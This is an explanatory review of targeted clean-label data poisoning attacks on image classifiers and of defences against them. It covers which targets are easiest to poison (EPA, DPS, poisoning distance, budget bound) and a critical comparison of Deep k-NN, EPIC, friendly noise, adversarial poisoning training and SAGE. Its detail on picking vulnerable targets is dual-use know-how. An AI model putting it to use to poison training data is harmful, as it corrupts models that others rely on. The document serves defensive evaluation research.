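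Huang and colleagues also tried every combination of target class and poison class on a tenth of CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10%. Frogs were the easiest targets and trucks the hardest, and trucks also made the weakest poisons. Each success rate came from only five targets with two training runs each, so one unusual target could shift it substantially. Huang and colleagues concluded that the individual image matters more than the pair of classes.

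Chance during the victim's training also affects whether an attack succeeds. For one photograph of a bird, Huang and colleagues made six sets of 500 poisoned dog images from different random seeds and trained 300 victim models on each set. The six sets worked about equally well, but within each set only roughly half of the victims labelled the bird a dog. A single run on this bird would have been misleading whether it succeeded or failed, because it could not have shown that the attack works about half the time.

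Differences between targets can only appear if the attack sometimes fails. In their dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues attacked each of the 1,099 test images once and succeeded every time, so their results cannot show which images are easier to attack.

### How much success rates vary

Xu and colleagues measured the variation on a larger scale in a study first published as *Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025). They revised it in September 2026, reversing one of its conclusions. They attacked each of the first 100 planes in the CIFAR-10 test set with all nine possible poison classes, which gives 900 combinations. They used gradient matching with a poisoning rate ρ of 1%. For each combination, they trained eight ResNet-18 victims from different random weights.

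The attack succeeded in 78.94% of all runs, but it succeeded in all eight runs for 58.67% of the combinations and in three or fewer for 17.44%. The average therefore doesn't describe the many combinations where the attack is almost certain to work, or the smaller group where it usually fails.

Chance alone would produce some of this variation. If all 900 combinations had the same true success rate of 78.94%, about 15% of them would succeed in all eight runs and 1.3% in three or fewer. Both actual shares were far higher, so the combinations' true success rates differ. Eight runs are too few to measure any one combination precisely, since an attack with a true success rate of 69% has a 5% chance of succeeding in all eight. The exact shares apply only to planes and to white-box attacks.

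### Predicting which targets are vulnerable

Attacking every possible target many times takes a lot of computing time, so Xu and colleagues looked for measures that require only clean training. They started from the hypothesis that an image is easier to poison if networks find it hard to classify. To measure how hard an image is, they train M clean networks for N epochs each, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. After every epoch they check whether the network labels the image correctly. The ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct labels:

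$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}$$

Here f_{m,n} is network m after epoch n, y_t is the target's correct label, and the bracket with the 1 in front counts as 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. "Ergodic" refers to averaging over time. Suppose that two networks, trained for five epochs each, label a photograph of a plane as follows:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
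|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | bird | plane | plane | plane | plane |
| Network 2 | ship | bird | plane | plane | plane |

Seven of the ten labels are correct, so the EPA is 0.7. Both networks classify the photograph correctly by the end, so their final labels alone would not distinguish it from a plane photograph that both had classified correctly from the first epoch. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each, producing 4,000 labels per image. Under transfer learning, they average the network's confidence in the correct label instead of counting correct labels.

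The finished network's confidence would take less computation to measure than EPA. To test whether it could replace EPA, Xu and colleagues compared two groups of plane images, with "bird" as the poison class. The first group had an average EPA of 0.9955 and the second 0.9249, but the finished network was almost certain of the correct label in both. The attack succeeded in 46.8% of runs on the first group and 90.5% on the second. This shows that EPA adds information about confidently classified images. Because the second group included only images with a final confidence above 0.98, the experiment doesn't rule out that confidence is useful when it varies more widely.

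EPA requires the correct label, which a defender may not have for new inputs. The revised study therefore adds the dominant prediction score (DPS), which is the share of the most frequent label, whether or not it is correct:

$$\mathrm{DPS}=\max_{y}\ \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y\}$$

For the plane in the table, DPS is also 0.7. If the networks had labelled it "ship" eight times and "plane" twice, DPS would be 0.8 but EPA only 0.2. DPS is never lower than EPA, so a low DPS guarantees a low EPA.

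Xu and colleagues ranked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by DPS. The most frequent label was correct for 99.55% of the top 2,000 images but, by their figures, for only 911 (46%) of the bottom 2,000. They stress the agreement at the top, which is useful to someone looking for hard targets. A defender looking for vulnerable images can trust a low DPS as a sign of low EPA, but will miss images that the networks consistently mislabel.

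### How well the prediction works

In the main test, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each of the ten classes. They attacked every image using eight random starts for each of the nine poison classes, for 72,000 runs in total. For planes, gradient matching succeeded in 47.28% of runs on high-EPA images and 93.83% on low-EPA images.

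The difference was smaller for cats and dogs. Xu and colleagues explain that these classes are easier to poison in general because they are hard for networks to classify. Clean accuracy was about 83% for cats and 86% for dogs, but above 90% for every other class.

Errors that a clean network would make anyway also count as successes, but they explain only part of the gap. A clean network gives each image one label, which can match at most one of the nine poison classes. So these errors could add at most 11 percentage points to the average for low-EPA images, which is about a quarter of the gap for planes.

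The transfer-learning tests avoid this problem because Xu and colleagues used only images that all the clean networks classified correctly at the end of training. Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of high-EPA targets and 28.4% of low-EPA targets. For bullseye polytope, the rates were 49.8% and 94.7%. EPA therefore also separates easy from hard targets among images that a clean model gets right.

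EPA also predicted attack success on a second architecture, VGG-13. With "bird" as the poison class, gradient matching succeeded in 22% of runs on high-EPA images, 78% on medium-EPA images and 100% on low-EPA images. The published rates are all multiples of 1/32, which fits four images per group with eight runs each, so this test is much smaller than the one on ResNet-18.

Most of these comparisons use images from the two ends of the EPA scale. The 72,000 runs use only the top and bottom 5% of each class, which leaves out 90% of the images. Xu and colleagues therefore also picked 200 plane images at random and measured the correlation between EPA and attack success. A correlation of −1 would mean that success falls in a perfectly straight line as EPA rises, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship.

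| Measure | Gradient matching | Bullseye polytope |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | −0.144 | −0.511 |
| DPS | −0.095 | −0.390 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. For EPA, this is 26% under bullseye polytope but only 2% under gradient matching. With 200 targets, the 95% interval for EPA's correlation of −0.144 runs from about −0.28 to just below zero, while the interval for DPS's correlation of −0.095 includes zero. Under gradient matching, which Xu and colleagues used for their largest experiment, their data don't support their claim that DPS is a reliable substitute for EPA.

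The weak correlation is compatible with the large gap between the extremes. Gradient matching succeeds on most planes, which leaves little variation to predict, and its success rate may fall sharply only near the top of the EPA scale. Xu and colleagues describe three cars that fit this pattern. The attack succeeded in 99% of runs on the car with an EPA of 0.0275, 90% on the one with 0.6775, and only 22% on the one with 0.9988. A straight line fits such a curve poorly. EPA therefore seems better at identifying a small group of hard targets than at ranking ordinary ones.

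On TinyImageNet, the two versions of the study reached opposite conclusions. Both tested attacks on images of one class, using the same two poison classes and 50 poisons (a rate ρ of 0.05%). The table gives the success rates.

| Attack and poison class | High EPA, 2025 | Low EPA, 2025 | High EPA, 2026 | Low EPA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, class 1 | 19% | 81% | 66% | 25% |
| Bullseye polytope, class 1 | 3% | 78% | 72% | 34% |
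| Gradient matching, class 2 | 53% | 100% | 78% | 53% |
| Bullseye polytope, class 2 | 34% | 78% | 59% | 75% |

In 2025, Xu and colleagues concluded that EPA also predicts vulnerability on TinyImageNet. In the revision, low-EPA images were harder to poison in three of the four comparisons, and they withdrew the claim. They suspect that networks learn TinyImageNet too poorly from 500 images per class, so predicted labels fluctuate during training and EPA becomes unreliable.

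The samples may also be too small to support either conclusion. The 2025 version used four images per group, and the rates in the revision are consistent with the same number. Success varied so much between images in the same group that even the 41-point gap in the first row of the 2026 results is less than 1.5 standard errors.

### The effect of the poison class

EPA gives each image a single score, but the difficulty of an attack can also depend on the poison class, the class the attacker wants the image labelled as. For each target class and poison class, Xu and colleagues averaged the success of gradient matching over their 100 high- and low-EPA images. They left out combinations that a clean network already mislabelled as the attacker wanted. The table compares the poison classes with the lowest and highest success rates for each target class. It also gives the poisoning distance δ and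 the budget bound τ, which take the poison class into account. Higher values of either should mean a harder attack.

| Target class | Success, lowest and highest | δ, lowest and highest | τ, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57%, 74% | 0.119, 0.105 | 0.24%, 0.19% |
| Car | 83%, 90% | 0.124, 0.112 | 0.17%, 0.10% |
| Bird | 60%, 84% | 0.114, 0.097 | 0.24%, 0.14% |
| Cat | 92%, 99% | 0.093, 0.095 | 0.05%, 0.04% |
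| Deer | 86%, 99% | 0.123, 0.092 | 0.22%, 0.12% |
| Dog | 91%, 98% | 0.115, 0.102 | 0.10%, 0.25% |
| Frog | 83%, 98% | 0.137, 0.112 | 0.20%, 0.16% |
| Horse | 69%, 87% | 0.106, 0.137 | 0.08%, 0.12% |
| Ship | 67%, 93% | 0.119, 0.085 | 0.34%, 0.23% |
| Truck | 80%, 95% | 0.125, 0.106 | 0.13%, 0.06% |

"Lowest" and "highest" refer to the poison classes with the lowest and highest success rates. The choice of poison class changed the success rate by 26 percentage points for ships and 24 for birds, but by only 7 for cars, cats and dogs. Attacks on cats and dogs succeeded so often that the choice could make little difference.

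The poisoning distance δ measures how far a clean network's weights must move before it gives the target the poison class. (It has nothing to do with δ_i, the change to a training image in the attacker's optimisation problem.) Xu and colleagues compute the gradient g that would teach a clean network with weights w_c to assign the target x_t to the poison class y_p. They then look for the shortest single step along it that achieves this:

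$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta g)=y_p\},\qquad g=\nabla_w\,\ell\big(f(x_t;w_c),\,y_p\big)$$

The search starts with a step size η of 1 and doubles it until the network outputs the poison class. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest step known to fail and the smallest known to work, until the interval is no wider than 0.0001. The search assumes that if one step is large enough, all larger steps work too, which need not be true of a neural network. Xu and colleagues average the result over eight clean networks.

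Computing δ for all nine poison classes takes 1.3 seconds per image and network. It requires only the network's weights, so someone who has downloaded a model could calculate δ for their own photograph without the training data.

As predictors, δ and τ each get eight of the ten target classes right. Both fail for horses, while δ also fails for cats and τ for dogs. Random guessing would get at least eight of ten right 5% of the time, so the table alone is modest evidence.

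Xu and colleagues also compared every pair of poison classes for each of their 1,000 images and found that, on average, larger differences in δ went with larger differences in success. This average doesn't show how often δ identifies the easier poison class for a single image. Within the high-EPA and low-EPA groups, δ and τ separated easy from hard targets better than EPA did.

### What the budget bound measures

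The measure τ comes from a theorem in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023), a study of attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. Lu, Kamath and Yu asked how much poisoned data an attacker needs to make training produce one particular set of weights, w_p. Training can settle at w_p only if the gradient of the loss there is zero over the clean and poisoned data combined. If the gradient over the clean data D_c alone is not zero at w_p, the poisoned data has to cancel it.

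The theorem uses the inner product of w_p with the gradient. For a standard classification loss with c classes, this product cannot fall below −W((c−1)/e) for any training example, however extreme. W is Lambert's function, the inverse of x·eˣ, and here e is the base of natural logarithms. Because each poison can cancel only a limited amount, the attacker needs at least

$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\,g(D_c)\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\ 0\right\}$$

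poisons per clean training example, where g(D_c) is the average gradient over the clean data. At the low rates used in targeted attacks, this ratio is almost the same as the poisoning rate ρ. Xu and colleagues take w_p from the calculation of δ, using the clean weights after the shortest step that gives the target the poison class.

They also print the denominator as W(c − 1/e), which seems to be an error. For ten classes, the correct value is about 1.10, but the printed version gives about 1.72. If they used the printed version, their τ values are about 36% too low, but the order of targets and poison classes stays the same.

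Xu and colleagues introduce τ by asking how small a poisoning rate is enough to make a model misclassify a given target as the poison class. The theorem doesn't answer this question, because it gives a minimum only for reaching the weights w_p, and many other weights would also give the target the poison class. Lu and colleagues make the same point about their own attacks, which succeed if training reaches any suitable model. An attack could therefore work with fewer poisons than τ requires by leading the victim to other weights.

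Having more poisons than τ requires doesn't guarantee success either. Lu and colleagues derive the bound for poisons of any kind, but a clean-label attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. For neural networks, they prove only that the condition is necessary, so it may not be sufficient even to reach w_p.

The average values of τ in the table range from 0.04% to 0.34%, or roughly 20 to 170 poisons in CIFAR-10. The attacker had about 500 poisons, so the average τ was never high enough to rule out the attack, yet average success rates varied from 57% to 99%. In this study, τ is therefore useful for ranking attacks, but not as a safe limit on the amount of poisoned data.

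### Averages and worst cases

Xu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by its success on the hardest targets, those with the highest EPA, instead of its average success on random ones. This is a sensible test of an attack's power. Gradient matching's 47% success rate on high-EPA planes shows that it doesn't depend on targets that networks often misclassify even without poisoning, which the average over all planes cannot show.

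However, the hardest targets are the worst case for the attacker. If the attacker can choose an easy target, even the average understates the danger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use EPA to find easy targets, but consider the added risk limited because attackers could already find them by running many attacks.

The worst case for a defence is the target that is easiest to poison. Testing on the hardest targets would make almost any defence look good. In the VGG-13 experiment, bullseye polytope never succeeded on high-EPA images even without a defence, so a defence that did nothing would have a residual success rate of 0% on those images.

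An average over random targets can also conceal a serious failure. Suppose that 90% of possible targets are hard to poison and 10% are easy. Two invented defences produce these success rates:

| | Share of targets | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 90% | 40% | 0% | 8% |
| Easy targets | 10% | 95% | 95% | 23% |
| All targets | 100% | 45.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

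Both defences reduce the attack's average success rate from 45.5% to 9.5%, but defence A protects only the hard targets. An attacker who can recognise an easy target succeeds 95% of the time against defence A and 23% against defence B.

A real defence could plausibly behave like defence A. When Xu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate, low-EPA targets remained vulnerable at lower rates than high-EPA ones. A filter that removes most but not all of the poisons might protect the targets that are hard to poison and leave the easy ones exposed. The low average attack success rates that Han and colleagues report for their filter, SAGE, cannot rule this out.

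A researcher can avoid this ambiguity by testing a fixed number of targets from each group, such as 50 easy and 50 hard ones, and reporting both rates. Weighting each rate by its group's share of all possible targets, here 10% and 90%, still gives the overall average.

EPA is a convenient way to form the groups because it doesn't depend on the results of any attack. Where it predicts poorly, as on TinyImageNet, the researcher can instead attack each target several times without a defence and group the targets by the results. The comparison with the defence then needs new undefended runs, because some targets will have entered the easy group by luck. Attacks on those targets would succeed less often in a second test even if the defence did nothing.

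Xu and colleagues recommend giving low-EPA inputs extra protection, such as manual inspection, a check for disagreement between several models, or a certified defence. Their experiments show which targets most need protection, but they did not test these or any other defences on those targets.

The recommendation also requires the defender to know in advance which inputs might be attacked. This is realistic in some cases, such as Xu and colleagues' example of a specific face in a face recognition system. But EPA is defined for networks trained on clean data. If the training set already contains poisons, the defender would calculate EPA from networks that the attack has influenced.

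## Trials that compare defences

Comparisons of defences against triggerless attacks repeatedly test the same few methods. Deep k-NN, EPIC and SAGE filter out suspect images, while friendly noise and training on generated poisons keep every image and change what the network learns from it. Each team first tested its own method in its own set-up, and later trials have often produced very different figures.

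### Deep k-NN

Feature collision places a poisoned image of a bird among the planes in feature space, but the image keeps the label "bird". *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a defence based on this mismatch. The defender records each training image's features just before the last layer of a pretrained network, then finds the k images with the nearest features. If the most common label among those k images differs from the image's own label, the defender drops the image.

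If n poisons surround the target, k must be more than 2n so that clean images outnumber poisons among the k neighbours. Since the defender doesn't know n, Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the number of images per class. With a larger k, the neighbours include images from other classes, and the defence removes too many clean images. The method also needs enough images of the target's class. Aghakhani and colleagues found that when the poisons outnumbered those images, most poisons passed the test. For small classes, Peri and colleagues suggest copying images until all classes are the same size.

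Peri and colleagues tested their defence, Deep k-NN, on 16 sets of 50 feature collision poisons and 102 sets of five convex polytope poisons. It removed 799 of the 800 feature collision poisons and all 510 convex polytope poisons, along with 0.6% and 4.3% of the clean images respectively, and no attack succeeded. However, they counted only attacks that had worked without a defence, so even a useless defence would seem to stop some of them by chance. When they removed 10% of the images at random as a control, 33.2% of the convex polytope attacks failed. Some of these failures probably did result from removing poisons, since removing 10% of images at random takes out at least one of five poisons 41% of the time.

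### EPIC

Yang and colleagues look at gradients instead of features. To match the target's gradient, a poison's gradient has to move away from those of its own class. The poisons' gradients also don't move together, because each poison starts from a different base image. The poisons that matter most for the attack become isolated in gradient space early in training.

EPIC, short for Effective Poison Identification, starts with 10 to 30 epochs of normal training. It then chooses a set S of representative images, or medoids, in each class:

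$$S\in\arg\min_{S\subseteq V,\ |S|\le k}\ \sum_{i\in V}\ \min_{j\in S}\ \|g_i-g_j\|_2$$

Here V is the set of images in the class, g_i is the gradient of image i's loss, and k is the number of medoids allowed. To save time, Yang and colleagues use only the gradient at the input to the last layer and add medoids one by one with a greedy search. Every image then joins its nearest medoid. If no other image joins a medoid, EPIC drops that medoid as isolated. Training continues on the remaining images, and the procedure repeats every few epochs. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data, so the number of dropped images can add up over many rounds.

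Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on the benchmark's 100 published sets of gradient matching poisons. EPIC reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 1%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.95% to 90.26%. With fewer medoids, the attack success rate was 2.3% and accuracy was 92.50%, compared with 0.7% and 87.05% with more medoids. Under transfer learning, EPIC reduced the success of bullseye polytope from 86 of 100 trials to 1, with no loss of accuracy. The paper's theorem describes how dropping images affects the training loss and doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail.

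### Friendly noise

The same three researchers proposed a defence that removes nothing. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, start from the observation that a poison must match the target's gradient closely, so small changes to its pixels can spoil it. Strong random noise on every image would do this but would also make the images harder to learn from. For each image x_i, they therefore look for the largest noise ν that leaves the network's output nearly unchanged:

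$$\nu_i=\arg\min_{\|\nu\|_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_i+\nu)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\nu\|_2$$

The first term measures how much the noise changes the predicted probabilities, the second rewards larger noise, and λ balances the two. The noise can change any pixel by at most ζ, which is 16 out of 255. The defender computes this noise once, after five epochs, and from then on also adds new random noise to every image at every training step.

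In 20 trials of gradient matching at ε = 16, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 0% and lowered accuracy from 93.50% to about 91.5%. It did worse under transfer learning, where bullseye polytope still succeeded in 35% of trials and feature collision in 30%, and accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

Testing the components separately casts doubt on the need for the optimised noise. Uniform random noise of up to 32 also stopped all 20 attacks, and its accuracy of 91.61% was slightly higher than that of the combined versions that stopped them all. The published error bars are too small. For a rate of 75%, Liu and colleagues give ±4.19 points, which matches p(1 − p)/√N, but the correct standard error is 9.7 points.

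### Training on generated poisons

Adversarial training normally protects a network against altered test images by training it on such images. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts this idea to poisoning. At each training step, the defender randomly assigns about three-quarters of the batch as practice poisons and the rest as practice targets. The defender then alters the practice poisons with five steps of gradient matching, so that they push the network towards giving the practice targets the most common label among the practice poisons. The network then trains on all the images with their correct labels, so it repeatedly learns to classify targets correctly in the presence of poisons.

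Geiping and colleagues ran the same 20 trials for most attacks, with ε = 16, and let the attackers adapt to the defence where possible. The defence reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to 0%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours. Under transfer learning, it reduced the success rate of bullseye polytope from 100% to 10%.

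Simpler filters did better in that last setting. Activation clustering, which splits the features of each class into two groups and discards the smaller, stopped all 20 attacks. So did spectral signatures, which discards images that stand out along the main direction of variation in the features. Both kept accuracy above 91%, but Geiping and colleagues had given the filters the exact number of poisons. The same two filters were much weaker against gradient matching in networks trained from scratch. In 40-epoch tests by Yang and colleagues, the attack still succeeded 9% and 17% of the time, compared with 25% without a defence. A defence that works well in transfer learning may therefore fail in training from scratch, and the results for friendly noise show that the reverse can also happen.

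### SAGE

Han and colleagues give the defender more information by having an expert examine a few images from the suspect training set and confirm each one as clean or poisoned. By default, this verified set contains 22 images: two clean ones from each CIFAR-10 class and two poisons, both from the poison class.

To compare the remaining images with these, SAGE uses a network trained on CIFAR-100, which the attacker hasn't touched. During its training, the network has to predict the class of some images from their similarity to others with known classes, so it learns to place images of the same class close together. Han and colleagues then freeze the network and apply the same rule to poisons. Image i gets the score

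$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G} g_j\,e^{\tau s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where G is the verified set, s_ij is the cosine similarity between images i and j, and g_j is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. The number τ, which the network learns along with its weights, determines how much more the most similar images count. SAGE removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

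An image that is equally similar to all 22 verified images (2 poisons and 20 clean images) scores 2/22, or 9%, and stays in the training set. An image is removed only if the poisons outweigh the clean images in its score. If it has one similarity to both poisons and another to all the clean images, the first must exceed the second by ln(10)/τ. The appendix gives τ as 13.05 in one table and 3.53 in another for what seems to be the same configuration. The required difference is therefore either 0.18 or 0.65, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it's unclear how strict the detector was.

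### The comparison by Han and colleagues

Han and colleagues tested three attacks at three perturbation bounds. They ran 20 trials in each of the nine settings, with 500 poisons in the CIFAR-10 training set. The victim trained a new final layer in the feature collision and bullseye polytope trials, and a ResNet-18 from scratch in the gradient matching trials.

Besides SAGE, Deep k-NN and EPIC, Han and colleagues tested two other defences. Meta-Sift is designed to select a small clean subset of the data, but they used its ranking to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images instead. Its results here may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works when used as intended. Confusion Training, which was designed for backdoors, mixes deliberately mislabelled clean images into the data. The network then cannot learn the normal classes but still fits the poisons, which exposes them.

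The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. FC stands for feature collision, BP for bullseye polytope and GM for gradient matching.

| Attack, ε | No defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC | Meta-Sift | Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC, 8 | 15 (94.6) | 0 (92.6) | 0 (93.9) | 0 (94.7) | 15 (92.3) | 5 (94.7) |
| FC, 16 | 25 (94.6) | 0 (93.9) | 10 (94.3) | 0 (94.7) | 25 (92.6) | 5 (94.5) |
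| FC, 22 | 35 (94.6) | 0 (94.3) | 10 (94.8) | 0 (94.7) | 35 (92.6) | 20 (94.2) |
| BP, 8 | 100 (94.6) | 0 (93.7) | 20 (94.7) | 10 (94.7) | 25 (91.6) | 45 (94.2) |
| BP, 16 | 100 (94.6) | 0 (93.8) | 0 (93.9) | 15 (94.6) | 35 (92.4) | 70 (93.3) |
| BP, 22 | 95 (94.6) | 0 (94.3) | 10 (94.8) | 0 (94.7) | 40 (92.6) | 25 (95.0) |
| GM, 8 | 75 (94.9) | at most 5 (89.8) | 10 (89.7) | 10 (87.9) | 20 (89.1) | 10 (90.4) |
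| GM, 16 | 95 (94.9) | 5 (89.9) | 10 (90.1) | 5 (87.9) | 40 (89.5) | 15 (90.5) |
| GM, 22 | 100 (94.9) | at most 5 (90.3) | 5 (89.9) | 5 (88.1) | 60 (88.4) | 15 (91.2) |

Across the nine settings, the attacks succeeded in 128 of 180 trials without a defence. They succeeded in 59 trials against Meta-Sift, 42 against Confusion Training, 15 against Deep k-NN, 9 against EPIC and at most 3 against SAGE. The difference between SAGE and EPIC could be due to chance even if all the trials were independent. The trials may not be independent, because the benchmark's fixed draws would put the same targets in several settings. Feature collision contributes little to the comparison because it succeeded in only 3 to 7 of 20 trials without a defence.

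The defences differ much more clearly in their removal counts. Each cell gives the average number of true poisons caught, out of 500, followed by the total number of images removed. Han and colleagues report no such counts for Confusion Training.

| Attack, ε | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC, 8 | 490 / 995 | 34 / 221 | 388 / 9,192 | 37 / 1,000 |
| FC, 16 | 497 / 769 | 85 / 273 | 454 / 9,190 | 42 / 1,000 |
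| FC, 22 | 496 / 831 | 115 / 303 | 374 / 9,196 | 30 / 1,000 |
| BP, 8 | 500 / 847 | 65 / 252 | 448 / 9,243 | 70 / 1,000 |
| BP, 16 | 496 / 832 | 176 / 363 | 481 / 9,237 | 84 / 1,000 |
| BP, 22 | 500 / 858 | 219 / 406 | 427 / 9,290 | 105 / 1,000 |
| GM, 8 | 482 / 844 | 19 / 205 | 58 / 19,405 | 24 / 1,000 |
| GM, 16 | 480 / 897 | 39 / 225 | 60 / 20,174 | 51 / 1,000 |
| GM, 22 | 496 / 827 | 56 / 242 | 57 / 20,002 | 59 / 1,000 |

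Gradient matching at ε = 16 succeeded 5% of the time against both SAGE and EPIC. SAGE removed 897 images, of which 480 were poisons. EPIC removed 20,174, or 40% of the training set, and only 60 were poisons. SAGE therefore lost about one clean image for each poison it caught, while EPIC lost about 340. Yang and colleagues had described EPIC as dropping only a small number of clean images.

EPIC removed fewer poisons than random selection would have. Removing 40% of the images at random would also remove about 200 of the 500 poisons. After EPIC, the poisoning rate ρ in the remaining data had risen from 1% to about 1.5%, yet the attack almost always failed. It may have failed because the few poisons EPIC removed were the effective ones, or because the victim's training had changed.

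Han and colleagues' counts of the clean images SAGE removes are not entirely consistent. Their table lists 347 to 505 for the three attacks at ε = 8, but a later experiment on the make-up of the verified set gives about 180 to 220 for the same attacks when that set has equal numbers of clean examples from each class. SAGE's advantage over EPIC is far too large for this discrepancy to matter.

### Did the training recipes match?

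Networks trained from scratch on gradient matching poisons reached about 95% clean accuracy without a defence, but only 88% to 91% with any defence. Deep k-NN lost 5 points at ε = 8 even though it removed only 205 of 50,000 images. Data removal therefore seems unlikely to explain its drop in accuracy, though it plausibly could for a defence that removes 40% of the data.

Other trials of Deep k-NN found no comparable loss. Its accuracy was 0.6 points lower than without a defence in the tests of Yang and colleagues and 0.2 points higher in those of Liu and colleagues. Both used ResNet-18 and gradient matching. Han and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 in their backdoor tests, where they state that they used a single fixed recipe. In those tests, SAGE lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points for three of the four attacks and by 2.4 points for the other, compared with 4.6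 to 5.1 points against gradient matching.

A third sign comes from their test of the bullseye polytope attack on TinyImageNet, with a VGG-16 network trained from scratch on 100,000 images. SAGE removed 187 images and accuracy stayed at 61.7%, while deep k-NN removed 220 and accuracy fell to 55.8%. Removing about 200 images is unlikely to explain a difference of 6 points.

The most likely explanation is that the networks weren't all trained the same way. Han and colleagues don't state that the defended and undefended networks were trained with the same settings in the gradient matching tests. Data augmentation may have differed, but this is a guess based on their listing random crops and flips for the backdoor tests and not for these. In experiments by Geiping and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained for 40 epochs reached 92.01% accuracy with augmentation and 86.11% without it, though the two networks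 also trained on different poisons.

A difference in training recipe would affect the attack as well as accuracy. According to Geiping and colleagues, most changes to the victim's training, including a different learning rate or optimiser, lead the attacker to compute the wrong perturbations. The new recipe, rather than the filtering, could therefore have caused part of the fall from 95% to 5%.

At ε = 22, Deep k-NN removed 56 of the gradient matching poisons and Meta-Sift removed 59, but the attack then succeeded in 5% of trials with Deep k-NN and 60% with Meta-Sift. This gap is hard to explain by the number of poisons removed. Deep k-NN may have happened to remove the poisons that mattered most to the attack. Differences in training could also account for the gap.

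Two controls would separate the effect of a defence from the effects of the training recipe and of losing data. The first is to train on the full poisoned set with the same recipe as the defended networks. The second is to train with that recipe after removing the same number of images at random as the defence removes. Peri and colleagues included random removal in their first tests of Deep k-NN, but Han and colleagues report neither control.

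SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average in every CIFAR-10 setting. This is its most convincing result, because the number of poisons removed doesn't depend on how the victim trains afterwards. Detection was weaker on TinyImageNet, where SAGE found 126 of 250 poisons. The attack succeeded there in 2 of 20 trials, compared with 6 without a defence.

### The value of two confirmed poisons

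SAGE's designers compared it with other filters but gave only SAGE two confirmed poisons. From these, a defender can learn that an attack has taken place and which class it uses. The defender can then ignore nine-tenths of CIFAR-10 and search only the remaining 5,000 images, one in ten of which is a poison. A fairer test would let the other filters use that knowledge too, for example by restricting their removals to the poison class.

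Finding the two poisons could also require inspecting many more images than the 22 in the verified set. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert who inspects images at random and makes no mistakes would have to look at 200 on average to find two poisons. If the expert misses 86% of them, as the professional annotators in the study cited earlier did, the average is over 1,400. Investigators would need to inspect fewer images if something had already led them to the poisons, but that may happen only after the model has misclassified the target.

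The choice of clean examples also matters. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons to find a similar share of the rest. It also removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images. They didn't test what happens if the expert mistakenly confirms a poison as clean.

### Undefended baselines differ between studies

The table compares how often undefended gradient matching succeeded in different studies, all with ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% poisons.

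| Study | ε | Training epochs | Trials | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 8 | 40 | 100 | 25% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 | 200 | 100 | 45% |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 | 80 | not stated | 50% |
| Han and colleagues | 8 | 200 | 20 | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues | 16 | 80 | 20 | 75% |
| Geiping and colleagues | 16 | 40 | 20 | 90% |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 | 40 | 20 | 90% |
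| Han and colleagues | 16 | 200 | 20 | 95% |

The perturbation bound explains much of the variation, and the length of training explains some of the rest. When Yang and colleagues trained on the same 100 poison sets for 200 epochs instead of 40, the success rate rose from 25% to 45%, which matches the benchmark's own result for these poisons.

Neither factor explains why Han and colleagues measured 75% at ε = 8, since they also trained for 200 epochs. The earlier comparison with the benchmark showed that chance is also an unlikely explanation.

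Xu and colleagues measured an average of about 79% on planes, which is also far above the benchmark's average, although planes were among the harder classes to attack in their tests. Some other feature of the set-up must have made the attack stronger than in the benchmark. Researchers could make such differences traceable by publishing the poisons and the full training recipe, and by first reproducing the benchmark's 45%.

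Suppose that 2 of 20 attacks succeed against a defence. If 15 succeeded without it, as in the tests of Han and colleagues at ε = 8, the defence reduced successes by 87%. If only 5 (25%) succeeded without it, the reduction was 60%. A short training schedule can therefore make a defence look safe because few attacks succeed against it, even though few would have succeeded without it.

Deep k-NN shows how much the verdict on a single defence can vary:

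| Study | Attack, ε | Success without defence | Success with Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues | Convex polytope | 100% (by selection) | 0% |
| Geiping and colleagues | Bullseye polytope, 16 | 100% | 75% |
| Han and colleagues | Bullseye polytope, 16 | 100% | 0% |
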